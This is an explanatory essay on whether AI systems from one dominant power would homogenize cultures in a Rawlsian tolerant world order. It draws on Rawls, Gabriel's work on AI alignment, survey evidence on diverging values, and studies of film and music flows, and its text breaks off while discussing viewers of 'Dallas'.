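# Cultural Homogenization in a Tolerant World Led by One Power's AI

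## A world order that forbids force but permits influence

Cultural homogenization is the process by which societies become more alike in their values, ways of life, languages and institutions. People have argued about it since films, goods and textbooks began crossing borders in bulk. Artificial intelligence has renewed the argument because a single AI system can teach, advise and write for people in a hundred countries at once, and only a few companies build the systems that most of those people use.

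Suppose most countries depend on the AI systems of one state and its companies (the dominant power). States also maintain a minimal order, in which they jointly enforce a few rules, such as no aggression and respect for basic human rights, and leave everything else to each society. The dominant power obeys these rules and neither conquers nor threatens anyone, but its AI, media and money spread wherever people accept them. Would the societies of that world remain meaningfully different from one another?

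### An invented country

One of these countries, which we can call Halvia, has four million people and a language that nobody else speaks. Before the government can pass a law, it must bring it to district councils in which every trade and religious community has a seat. Grown children mostly live near their parents, and elders settle most quarrels over land before they reach a court. Halvia has no foreign soldiers on its soil and faces no trade sanctions. The dominant power may not even threaten to switch off the services it provides, since that would be coercion.

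A twelve-year-old Halvian learns mathematics and history from an AI tutor that a foreign company trained. The tutor is free and patient, and it speaks good Halvian. One evening she asks it whether she should try for a scholarship abroad although her grandmother is ill, and it answers. Her father, a civil servant, drafts a land bill with a foreign AI assistant. The first draft has individual titles, filing deadlines and a tribunal because most land bills worldwide have them. He tidies it up and sends it to the councils. Her brother wants a well-paid job in the capital. All such jobs require the dominant power's tools, and most require its language.

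Nobody has forced these people to do anything. Each of them would probably say that the tools make life better. Thirty years later the councils may still meet, but the bills they consider may look like everyone else's.

The story is made up, so it isn't evidence about what would happen. It does identify the questions to answer: which of these channels changes people, by how much, and whether Halvians would have a legitimate complaint if the changes added up.

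### The Law of Peoples

The best-known philosophical account of such an order is *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a book by the American philosopher John Rawls that expands his 1993 essay of the same title. Rawls asked what foreign policy a just liberal democracy should follow toward nonliberal societies, and concluded that it should tolerate many of them.

The actors in Rawls's theory are peoples. A people is a population with a common government, "common sympathies" and a firm attachment to a shared conception of right and justice. This definition includes a moral standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* points out that some existing states would fail it. Rawls contrasts peoples with states as many theories of world politics portray them, always seeking territory, prestige, converts and relative wealth. Peoples also have interests, but they pursue them only within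 terms that other peoples could accept. Rawls lists a liberal people's interests as security, territory, the well-being of citizens, political independence and a "free culture". He adds self-respect, which rests on a people's awareness of its history and cultural achievements.

Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not liberal, and they may have an official religion, reserve high office for its believers and do without one person, one vote. Rawls sets them these tests:

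- They have no aggressive aims and respect the political and social order of other societies.
- Their law secures basic human rights for everyone and imposes real moral duties, which members can recognize as more than commands backed by force.
- Their judges and officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common good, and will defend it in public.
- They consult their members through bodies that represent the groups people belong to, and officials owe dissenters a reasoned reply.

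Rawls invented his own country, Kazanistan, to show that this is possible. Only Muslims may hold its top offices, but people of other faiths can practise without fear, and dissent has led to reforms in women's rights. Halvia would also count as a decent people, provided it respects human rights. Rawls distinguishes liberal and decent peoples from three other kinds of society: outlaw states, which refuse to follow the common rules; burdened societies, whose history or poverty prevents them from building good institutions; and benevolent absolutisms, which respect human rights but give their members no meaningful say in political decisions.

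His list of human rights is deliberately short. It covers the rights to life, including subsistence and security; to freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; to enough liberty of conscience to protect religion and thought, though not necessarily equal liberty for every faith; to personal property; and to similar treatment in similar cases. It also protects ethnic groups from mass murder, but it omits the right to vote in free elections. A society that honours these rights and has no aggressive aims toward its neighbours is safe from sanctions and invasion.

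Eight principles then govern how peoples treat one another. In shortened form:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples respect this.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equals, and each is a party to the agreements that bind it.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may go to war in self-defence, but not to advance their interests.
6. They honour human rights.
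7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help societies whose circumstances keep them from having just or decent institutions.

Rawls allows an exception to the rule against intervention for grave violations of human rights. He took most of his eight principles from existing international law, and he defends them with a thought experiment. Representatives of the peoples choose the terms of their dealings from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how big their territory and population are or how strong their people is compared with the rest. A representative who may turn out to speak for Halvia has no reason to accept terms that favour the strong, so the representatives insist on equality and independence. Rawls argues that representatives of decent peoples would choose the same eight principles as representatives of liberal ones.

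Catherine Audard describes two opposing criticisms of the scheme. One is that it excuses too many limits on individual rights. The other, which she attributes to relativists such as John Gray, is that it spreads a liberal model to people around the world who never asked for one.

On an ordinary reading, nobody in the Halvia case has broken any of the eight principles. The tutor is a service that families chose. Rawls expects peoples to pursue their ends through diplomacy and trade, and he allows even a decent society with a religious mission to seek wider influence, as long as it leaves the independence and liberties of other societies intact.

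The answer depends on how much "independence" covers. If it means that no foreigner commands the Halvian government, Halvia is fully independent. Self-determination, a society's ability to decide its own institutions and way of life, may require more. Rawls hints at this broader reading, though his hints don't settle the case of the tutor. In a footnote, he accepts that a people may limit immigration partly to protect its political culture, so he did not think a culture had to accept whatever came across the border. As Tan (2001) points out in *Critical Notice*, Rawls's toleration also requires recognizing decent peoples as equal members of international society as well as leaving them alone.

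### Gabriel's bridge to AI

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) links this theory to AI. Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, asks whose values should guide alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values.

Gabriel, citing Rawls, argues that even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument would not convince everyone, because people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live. A developer who built the theory into AI anyway would be imposing it on everyone who disagreed, and with a powerful technology that could become a form of domination. Gabriel therefore looks for fair principles instead of the true theory. People with different moralities could each endorse these principles for their own reasons, which Rawls calls an overlapping consensus.

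One option is to let AI in each society follow that society's own principles of justice. Halvia's tutor would then have a Halvian outlook. Gabriel finds this attractive but thinks it has limits, for three reasons. Some societies accept oppressive practices, and an AI that followed local opinion would serve them. Societies with different but respectable principles still come into conflict. And advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country, much as the internet's basic design has shaped its use everywhere despite governments' efforts to localize it. He proposes human rights as common ground, since thinkers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all found grounds for them. He also considers asking what rules for AI people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and combining people's actual views through voting or some other method.

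A tutor bound by human rights would refuse to help a torturer, but those rights would give it no guidance on the scholarship and the grandmother. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but leave many situations without guidance, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but divide people more. This seems to be the weak spot of any minimal standard for AI. A minimal order among states can leave whatever its short list of rules doesn't cover to each society. But a tutor is useless if it can't answer questions beyond that list, so it has to rely on something more, which comes from its training.

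### How a language model gets its behaviour

The tutor is a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It begins as a set of random numbers. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code, to predict each piece from the pieces before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct pieces more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and many habits of thought, in proportions that depend on who wrote the text, and a language with four million speakers supplies very little of it.

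At this point the model can continue a sermon, a lawsuit or a stream of insults with equal ease. It has no steady manner. The developer supplies one in a further round of training, which usually starts with people writing examples of good answers for the model to imitate. Then come preferences. Raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their picks by giving each answer a score. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

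1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Finally the language model writes many answers, receives the scores as rewards, and the algorithm shifts its numbers toward whatever scores well. This last step is reinforcement learning, which Gabriel describes as learning by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Developers can replace some of the human picks with written ones: they set down principles for good behaviour in a document, and an AI model judges which of two answers fits the document better.

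In the scholarship example, the raters or the document's writers may tend to like answers that encourage a young person to follow her ambitions, and to find answers about duty to elders a little stifling. A few thousand comparisons on loosely related questions could then be enough to tilt the tutor's reply, without anyone writing a rule about grandmothers or intending to influence Halvia. The result is a set of default values, the values an AI model expresses when nobody has told it whose values to follow. The Halvian ministry of education can instruct the tutor to answer as a Halvian teacher would, which may change its replies a lot or only a little.

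### Two older names for influence without armies

Soft power is the more flattering of the two. The American political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term in his 1990 book *Bound to Lead*. He was arguing against predictions of American decline, according to *Joseph Nye and Soft Power* (2026), a course reader. Nye's *Soft Power and Higher Education* defines it as the ability to get what you want through attraction, without coercion or payment. A country's soft power comes from its culture, where others find it attractive; its political values, when it lives up to them; and its foreign policy, when others see it as legitimate. Nye places the ways of influencing others on a spectrum from coercion, through economic inducement and agenda setting, to pure attraction. Agenda setting includes arranging the choices so that some preferences look too unrealistic for anyone to voice. Nye also writes,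 in a passage reprinted in *Joseph Nye and Soft Power*, that soft power "depends on willing receivers".

Cultural imperialism, an accusatory term, is the thesis that a powerful country's media and markets impose its culture on weaker ones. The American media critic Herbert Schiller gave the classic statement of it in *Communication and Cultural Domination* (1976). In his definition, which *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory* treats as the theory's central proposition, a society enters the modern world system when its ruling layer is "attracted, pressured, forced, and sometimes bribed" into shaping institutions to match the values and structures of the system's dominating centre. Schiller had newly independent countries in mind. In a passage that *Cultural Imperialism* quotes, he asked what liberation is worth if the defeated ruler's values survive and undermine it. Other writers have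 stretched the term, and *Cultural Imperialism* draws on the critic John Tomlinson to separate four uses of it: the dominance of foreign media, the domination of one nation by another, the spread of consumer capitalism, and the spread of modernity itself.

Halvia's situation matches neither definition exactly. Nye excludes payment from soft power, but the minimal order allows it, so the dominant power's companies may subsidize the tutor, fund the schools and outbid local employers. The order rules out "forced", one of Schiller's four verbs, and any pressure that amounts to a threat. It still permits attraction, as well as some payments, such as foreign companies' scholarship programmes, that a Halvian might consider bribery.

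### How close the world of late 2026 comes

American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the strongest AI models the public can use, which resembles the scenario. But the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese. They trail the American leaders by months and have spread widely, including among American businesses, because they are cheap and easy to adapt. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Aditya Vashistha, 2026), an opinion essay in *Time*, presents the AI race as a contest between Washington and Beijing in which the rest of the world has little say. In that account, there are two dominant powers, or one and a strong challenger.

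Market shares are a poor guide to which power's AI leads. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count its users, but nobody can fully count the users of a model that anyone may copy. Rankings by users or revenue therefore tend to understate the share of Chinese models, many of which can be freely copied. Rankings by downloads include copies that nobody uses.

The present world also lacks the scenario's ban on force. Real governments still invade, impose sanctions and cut off supplies, so a country choosing its AI today has to consider those threats as well as its culture. A rival supplier helps with the threats, and so does sovereign AI, which a country builds or runs itself to depend less on foreign suppliers. The cultural problem is harder to solve. If the Halvian ministry downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, no foreign company can switch it off. But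 unless the ministry retrains the model, the twelve-year-old will still get an answer shaped largely by text and preferences from elsewhere. Retraining would require money, engineers and possibly far more written Halvian than four million people have produced.

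## How cultural difference between societies is measured, and how it has changed

People need to decide which similarities matter before they can tell whether foreign AI is making Halvia more like other countries. Halvians could all wear imported shoes and still govern themselves in a way no other country does. They could also wear national dress at festivals and otherwise live exactly as people do abroad.

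### Five layers that change at different speeds

Culture includes at least five things: the products people buy and enjoy, their everyday practices, their language, their values and their institutions. These don't change together. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) cites an estimate that a language dies out every ten days. Birth rates fall and divorce becomes more common in most countries that modernize, whatever their traditions. But the values that people in different countries report to interviewers have grown further apart over the past forty years.

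Talhelm, who teaches at the University of Chicago, suggests that money explains much of the contrast. Living alone requires money for rent, and a wife with her own wages can more easily leave a violent husband, so rising incomes change these behaviours in the same direction everywhere. But people can believe in God at any income. Talhelm proposes that modernization sometimes affects values as water affects a seed, giving people resources to become more of what they already were. He has not yet worked out when this hypothesis should apply. The analogy also fits AI imperfectly, because an AI tutor, unlike water, comes with default values.

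Societies may differ less in everyday practices than one would expect, and so have less difference to lose. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate various behaviours are in various settings, such as laughing out loud in a library or kissing in a job interview. The answers depended far more on the setting than on the society. For 22 of the societies, the researchers compared their 2023–24 ratings with ones another team had collected in 2000–03. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 and listening to music on headphones in 21, while flirting had become less acceptable in 18. The shifts were small, and the participants weren't randomly sampled. Most of the societies changed in similar ways, so they did not necessarily become more alike.

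Institutions can become alike in form but still work differently. Talhelm gives the example of Japanese universities, which have laboratories, doctoral students and tenure like American ones. But they more often hire their own graduates as professors and base pay more on seniority, so people move around less. This fits a wider pattern in Japanese life. In a study of 39 cultures, people in Japan reported the fewest opportunities to meet anyone new. Halvia's councils risk the reverse, keeping their local form while their content comes from abroad.

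Halvia could surely lose its own products and tastes and still be distinct in more than name. It is harder to say whether the same is true of language. Americans, Canadians and Australians mostly share one and remain separate societies, though fairly similar ones. Halvian society could survive the loss of its language, but the loss would be serious because Halvians could no longer easily read their grandparents' letters or anything the councils ever wrote down.

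Values and working institutions seem more central to what makes a society distinct. By Rawls's definition, if Halvians gave up their shared conception of right and justice, they would become a different people within the same borders. A practical test is whether being born in Halvia still affects how a person lives, such as who settles a quarrel over land or what a granddaughter owes her family. If these things are the same as abroad, Halvia is distinct in name only, however many people speak its language.

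### The fixation index

Researchers have better measurements of values than of most other layers of culture, largely because of the World Values Survey. Since 1981, its researchers have interviewed representative samples of adults in many countries about religion, family, politics and morals, in rounds called waves. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) used the answers to calculate distances between countries. They used the fixation index, a statistic from population genetics that measures how far two populations differ in their gene variants. They treated each survey question as a position in the genome and each possible answer as a variant.

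The index rests on a distinction between within-society variation, which is how much people differ inside each society, and between-society variation, which is how much the societies differ from one another. The formula is

fixation index = (total variation − average within-society variation) / total variation.

"Variation" here means the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. We pick both people from the combined population to measure total variation, and from the same society to measure variation within societies.

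Suppose 90 percent of people in Halvia and 10 percent in the dominant power say yes when asked whether grown children should live near their parents. Two random Halvians disagree if the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability is the same in the dominant power. When the two populations are combined with equal weight, half the people say yes, so two random people disagree with a probability of 0.5. The index is (0.5 − 0.18) / 0.5 = 0.64.

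The table shows three other cases. In two of them, the societies' opinions move toward a midpoint, partway in one case and all the way in the other. In the last, Halvians adopt the dominant power's opinion.

| Yes in Halvia | Yes in the dominant power | Within-society variation | Total variation | Fixation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
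| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that the scale isn't linear. A country at 0.2 is further away than one at 0.1, but not twice as far. With two equal populations whose combined opinion splits evenly, the index is the square of the gap between them. When the split goes from 90/10 to 70/30, the gap halves from 80 points to 40, but the index drops by three quarters, from 0.64 to 0.16.

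The team applied the index to 170,247 people in 80 countries, using survey waves from 2005 to 2014, and averaged it over all the questions they judged to be cultural. Canada's distance from the United States is 0.026, Britain's 0.046, Japan's 0.115, China's 0.150 and Egypt's 0.234. If we pooled Americans and Chinese, roughly 15 percent of the variation in their answers would lie between the two countries and 85 percent within them. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States but 0.261 from each other, farther apart than the United States and Egypt. Distance from the United States therefore doesn't rank countries from Western to non-Western. The average distance between regions of the same country is 0.11 in India, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States.

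The index has the advantage of comparing whole distributions of answers. Brazil and Turkey score almost the same on a popular scale of individualism, at 38 and 37, but Brazilians disagree with one another more, which a comparison of averages misses. People in some countries are more inclined to choose extreme answers, so the team merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important". As a result, two societies can look identical on the index even if one favours something mildly and the other strongly.

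The 15 percent figure for the United States and China looks large next to similar ratios for groups inside countries, though the methods differ and the comparison is rough. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023), in *Endogenous Partitions*, calculated those ratios from about 200 survey questions. In the most recent wave, gender accounted for 1.3 percent of the variation in values within the average country, ethnicity for 3.4 percent, political party for 9.0 percent and religion for 13.4 percent. A society can therefore be distinct without its members agreeing on most things.

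### Cowen's argument about trade

In *Creative Destruction* (2002), the American economist Tyler Cowen argues that trade makes societies more alike while giving each person more variety. He writes that countries become "commonly diverse" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2012). Differences survive but are no longer tied to places, so a Halvian can eat Thai food and someone in Bangkok can hang a Halvian rug. In his Wilson Quarterly essay *The Fate of Culture*, Cowen complains that critics of globalization look mainly at whether societies offer the same choices and tend to ignore how many more choices each society now offers.

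In the numerical example, Cowen's world is the one where both societies split 50/50. A Halvian's chance of meeting a compatriot who disagrees with her rises from 0.18 to 0.50. Total variation hasn't fallen, but the two societies no longer differ. *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), a review of Cowen's book by a half-convinced reader, objects that he never defines cultural diversity. The index supplies a definition under which his two claims are compatible.

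But they don't have to come true together. If Halvians just adopt the dominant power's opinion, the index also falls to 0, but neither society becomes more varied and the total drops from 0.50 to 0.18. Trade in goods probably does work much as Cowen describes, since shops can add foreign products to local ones. It is less clear that an AI tutor would work that way if it gave similar advice to every child. The index falls in both cases, so telling them apart also requires measuring variation within societies.

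Counting options also misses that some ways of life work only if most people follow them. A Halvian can watch a foreign film by herself, but she can't have the elders settle a land quarrel if her neighbour prefers to sue. If only half the population prefers the Halvian way, few people can live by it, even though everyone is free to prefer it.

### Forty years of diverging values

Modernization theory, influential in the mid-twentieth century, predicted that economic development would bring the cultures of poorer countries into line with Western standards (Bonikowski, 2010, *Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity*). The largest test of this prediction on values found nearly the opposite.

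Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions about values, asked in all seven waves, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country. They then measured how widely countries were spread out on each question in each wave by calculating the standard deviation of the country averages. Unlike the fixation index, this measure ignores disagreement within countries, which they measured separately.

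The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, and by 28 percent across all 40, according to Talhelm. The largest rise that Jackson and Medvedev describe was 141 percent, on whether homosexuality is justifiable. The spread grew by 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. It grew most on questions about whether individuals may live as they choose or should defer to the group.

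This happened mostly because Western countries became more permissive while averages in Asia and Africa changed little. Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between the first surveys that asked and the most recent ones, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

Getting rich doesn't seem to be enough to produce Western values. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. The two places grew closer on whether children should learn responsibility, although Talhelm cites this value as a sign of divergence. The share of people who want children to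 learn it rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5.

Talhelm also looks for growing differences inside China, where fewer things vary than between countries. Provinces with a history of rice farming, which required neighbours to share labour and irrigation, tend to be more collectivist than wheat-growing ones. He measures collectivism from census data, such as how many households contain three generations. The correlation between rice farming and collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although the rice provinces' economies grew faster. This is weak evidence at best, because with only about thirty provinces, a difference of that size between two correlations could easily be chance.

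Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike. In Jackson and Medvedev's data, the statistical association between geographic closeness and similarity in values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Countries with similar religions also tended to share values, even after the researchers allowed for wealth and location. Talhelm similarly reports that between 1992 and 2011, values converged among European Union countries and diverged between them and the rest of Europe. A small country like Halvia can therefore stay quite unlike the dominant power and still become less distinct from its neighbours.

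Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis on countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves, because the survey added countries over time and a more varied set of countries would show a wider spread even if nobody's values had changed. They still found divergence. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the spread did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. On the seven questions that diverged most, the spread levelled off after the fifth wave. The overall trend was gradual, at about 0.004 per wave on the scale from 0 to 1.

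The slowdown could mean that the world has settled into lasting blocs, or that the West changed first and other countries are following. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 10 to 90 percent in two countries, but thirty years later in one than in the other. The gap between them widens and then closes, so a survey that ended halfway would show divergence. The data can't rule this out, but the Asian and African averages had barely moved after forty years, so if those countries are following, most are doing so very slowly.

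Jackson and Medvedev also measured disagreement inside countries and found no general trend, since it rose in some countries and fell in others. Values have therefore not followed either half of Cowen's pattern, in which societies become more alike while their members become more varied. Cowen was writing mainly about goods and art, so he could accept this, but it would be a mistake to apply his conclusion to values. The researchers found that the countries whose citizens agree most tend to differ most from the rest of the world. Examples include Sweden and Norway, as well as China and Ghana, whose values are quite different.

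### Studies that found convergence

Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, got a more mixed result from the same survey. They compared 18 countries, chosen to represent the world's cultural diversity, in 1995–98 and again in 2010–14, with about 30,000 respondents each time. Overall, the countries shifted toward traits typical of rich Western societies. They diverged on moral questions such as abortion, divorce and homosexuality, as in Jackson and Medvedev's study. The importance people placed on religion, work, family, friends and leisure changed, but the countries stayed about as far apart. The countries converged on the qualities parents want in their children, moving away from religion and obedience and toward independence and responsibility.

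The two studies conflict on obedience, which Jackson and Medvedev list among the values that diverged most. Kaasa and Minkov used fewer countries, started some fifteen years later and assessed the child-rearing questions as a group, and any of these choices could account for the difference. A result that depends on such choices is weak evidence for a general claim about how families around the world are changing. The divergence on moral questions looks more reliable because it appears in both studies.

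Other disagreements come from confusing the direction in which societies change with the distance between them. Santos and colleagues found that 39 of 53 countries moved toward individualist values between 1960 and 2011, according to *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents*. Countries can move in the same direction while the gaps between them grow, as happened with attitudes toward homosexuality in Canada and Hong Kong, so this finding does not by itself show convergence. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Talhelm quotes, expected development to push societies in a common direction on "parallel trajectories", with the gaps staying roughly the same.

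A society can also change a great deal without becoming more like any other. *Cultural Churn*, a preprint, uses the fixation index to compare each country with its own past instead of with other countries. Of the 71 countries it covers between 1989 and 2022, some changed within several years by as much as separate nations differ, and others hardly changed at all. Countries that were modernizing faster tended to change more. If Halvians think very differently in thirty years, that alone won't show that the dominant power has absorbed them, because their new views may be no closer to that power's.

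### What the surveys can't yet show

Jackson and Medvedev's data end in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late November of that year, so the surveys can't show how chatbots affect values. They do cover four decades in which American films, brands and websites reached most of the world, and values still diverged. This is good evidence that exposure to a powerful culture isn't enough to make other people share its values. Exposure may still have had an effect, since values might have diverged even faster without it. The evidence also may not apply to chatbots, which, unlike films, can answer a child's questions about her own family.

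The 40 questions also leave out a great deal. Jackson and Medvedev could only use questions that interviewers had asked in every wave, and none of those covered how people settle a quarrel over land. They add that the survey may miss some groups, such as indigenous peoples. A small culture could disappear without changing its country's average.

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026. The Greek research organization diaNEOsis has published results for Greece, where people reported more interest in politics than in the previous wave. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that researchers in Britain won a £1 million grant to carry out their part in 2026. As of May 2026, the survey's news page carried no announcement of combined data from the wave, and results from one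 country can't show whether countries are converging.

Even the full results will be hard to interpret. If values in two countries move closer between 2022 and 2026, the cause might be AI, but it might equally be a war, inflation or a change of government. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know which respondents use it and for what. Ideally, they would also question the same people again later, but the World Values Survey interviews a new sample in each wave.

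## What foreign films, television and music have done to cultures

Researchers have sometimes isolated the effects of older media. A hill may block a television signal, or a radio mast may stand close to a border, so that some people receive foreign programmes and similar people nearby don't. Comparisons between such groups are the closest thing to evidence about what the dominant power's media and AI might do to Halvia.

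### Schiller's argument and Tomlinson's reply

Herbert Schiller first made his case in *Mass Communications and American Empire* (1969). After the Second World War, American diplomats argued for the free flow of information, the principle that governments shouldn't stop news and programmes at the border. Schiller thought that a free flow between unequal countries would run mostly in one direction. A poor country that opened a television station needed programmes, and an old American series cost far less than a new local one. The station also needed income, so it sold advertising, often to foreign companies. The country thus imported America's commercial model of television along with its programmes, and viewers learned to want the advertised products. On this account, even a locally made soap opera can serve the system if it follows that model.

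The argument holds only if programmes flow mainly from the powerful country to the others, people there watch them, viewers adopt the values in them, and local culture gives way as a result.

In *Cultural Imperialism* (1991), John Tomlinson complained that critics counted imported programmes and then inferred that viewers had absorbed the values in them, which the critics still needed to show. He also asked who may speak for a culture when its members enjoy the programmes that its spokesmen deplore. And he doubted that "imposition" was the right word for the spread of city life, wage labour and consumer goods. He saw a general process of modernization that no country directs, and that gives people more to buy without giving them a sense of what to live for.

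Schiller's defenders can answer the complaint about evidence only by providing it. Tomlinson's point about direction matters less here, because the scenario has a dominant power with identifiable companies, and Halvia's councils could decline whether or not anyone in those companies intended it.

### From one-way traffic to worldwide catalogues

Schiller was right about the flow of television in his own time. Kaarle Nordenstreng and Tapio Varis surveyed the television schedules of about fifty countries for UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, and published the results in 1974 as *Television Traffic: A One-Way Street?* A few countries, led by the United States, supplied the rest of the world with programs, mostly entertainment, while American stations imported almost nothing. The method was crude because it gave an afternoon American western the same weight as the local evening news,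 but the imbalance was too large for that to explain.

After Netflix expanded its streaming service to 243 territories in 2016, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2017) asked whether it was spreading American films or films from every country. They measured each country's "reach", the average share of the world's population that can get its films. Suppose a country has made three films. One is available everywhere, one is available to half the world's people, and one is available nowhere. The country's reach is then 50 percent. If the first film is worth twice as much as each of the others, it counts double, and the reach rises to 62.5 percent.

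Aguiar and Waldfogel compared Netflix with cinemas in 56 countries. In cinemas, the reach of American films was a third to a half greater than that of the next most widely distributed films, such as British, German and French ones. On Netflix, American films still had the greatest reach, but by a smaller margin. Films from nearly everywhere, including most small countries, had a smaller reach on Netflix than in cinemas. Only films from Hong Kong, Norway and Chile had a larger one.

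Broocks and Studnicka (2021), in *Gravity and trade in video on demand services*, combined data on streaming catalogues with data on what viewers in 20 countries clicked on. Both the catalogues and the clicks fitted the gravity model, which economists use to predict trade in goods from the size of two economies and the distance between them. Sending a film to the other side of the world costs nothing, so the distance that still matters is presumably cultural.

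The United States used to export more film and television than it imported, but since 2020 it has imported more, according to Chalaby's *Streaming giants and the global shift*, a study of Netflix, Amazon Prime Video and Disney+. Chalaby attributes the change to these platforms building up huge libraries and buying foreign assets. He thinks they have been good for local producers and bad for local broadcasters. The change would not have reassured Schiller much, because when a platform buys a Spanish drama for its worldwide library, the purchase counts as an American import, but an American company still decides whether to buy it and whom to show it to. Control over distribution has become more concentrated than it was when each country had its own broadcasters.

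### Music people play when everything is available

Music offers a better test of whether people abandon local products, because songs are cheap to make and nearly every country makes some. In *Pop Internationalism*, Ferreira and Waldfogel (2010) collected pop charts going back to 1960 from 22 countries, covering almost the whole world market. They found that countries' shares of the music trade were roughly proportional to the size of their economies, though the American share was well below proportional. Listeners strongly preferred music from their own country, and that preference grew sharply in the 2000s. Neither national MTV channels nor the spread of the internet reduced it. Some of the growth may be due to governments requiring radio stations to play local songs.

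Domestic artists took more of the places at the top of the charts in ten European countries as listeners moved from downloads to streaming, as Dalla Riva recounts in Can't Get Much Higher's *Your Next Favorite Artist Will Be Your Neighbor*. *‘Glocalisation’ of Music Streaming within and across Europe* (Page and Dalla Riva, 2023) examined the biggest songs of 2012, 2017 and 2022 in those countries. Page and Dalla Riva took up the question after British artists filled the British top ten for 2022.

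Whether a country like Halvia can expect similar gains may depend on its language and its size. A researcher quoted in a press release from AlphaGalileo, a research news service, credits the gains partly to language, since they appear in places such as Germany and Poland where local artists sing in a language of their own. Halvia has its own language too, but it lacks the advantage of size. A year later, Page and Dalla Riva titled their update *Big European countries are the winners in the latest music ‘glocalisation’ trends*.

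The charts also leave out most of what people hear. Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues (2023), in *An American bias in a local music streaming market?*, obtained data on nearly all streaming and downloads in France in 2017, and songs outside the charts made up 69 percent of the market. In the charts, French music did better than American music on both services. Outside them, American songs did better on streaming than in downloads, at the expense of French ones. The effect was largest for songs more than ten years old. Relative to a French song, an American song of that age had a 26 percent higher market share on streaming than in downloads.

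The American share could rise under streaming without any bias in the service. A shop counts a download once, however often the buyer plays it, whereas a streaming service counts every play, so the American share will rise if people replay old American songs more than old French ones. To test this explanation, Lumeau and colleagues examined about 15 million streams by 5,500 French subscribers to a European platform in 2019. They separated the songs that listeners had looked for themselves from those that the platform had suggested. If taste alone explained the rise, old American songs should have done about as well, relative to French ones, in both groups. They did better among songs recommended by the platform's algorithm, but not among songs on playlists compiled by the platform or by record companies.

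Lumeau and colleagues don't accuse anyone of intending this. A song from a big country is more likely to suit a large audience, so an algorithm that serves a large audience will pick it more often. The Halvian land bill included a tribunal for much the same reason. The effect may also reinforce itself. Side-Line's *Is Europe’s music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?* reports on a European study that gave a streaming service's recommendation tool lists of songs with no local artists. The share of local songs in the resulting recommendations was close to zero in every country.

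A Halvian minister of culture could find the charts reassuring even as the music Halvians played at home slowly became more American. It is unclear how much this should worry her. Algorithms supplied only 19 percent of the listening in the French data, and nobody has shown that hearing more old American songs makes French people less French in any other way.

### What viewers made of *Dallas*

In the 1980s *Dallas*, an American serial about a Texan oil family, was among the most widely exported programmes in the world, and critics of cultural imperialism often cited it. Few of those critics had asked viewers about it, but Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz did. For *The Export of Meaning* (1990), they had groups of friends watch an episode together at home and then retell it. The groups included Arab citizens of Israel, Jews from Morocco, recent immigrants from Russia, members of kibbutzim and Americans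 in Los Angeles.

The groups described the same programme very differently. The Arab and Moroccan viewers tended to retell it in order, as a family saga. The Americans and the kibbutz members talked about the characters' psychology. The Russians often skipped the plot and discussed what the producers wanted them to think. In the episode, one character leaves her husband, takes the baby and moves in with her former lover and his father. One Arab group agreed that she had gone home to her own father, where they thought a wife in her position would go.

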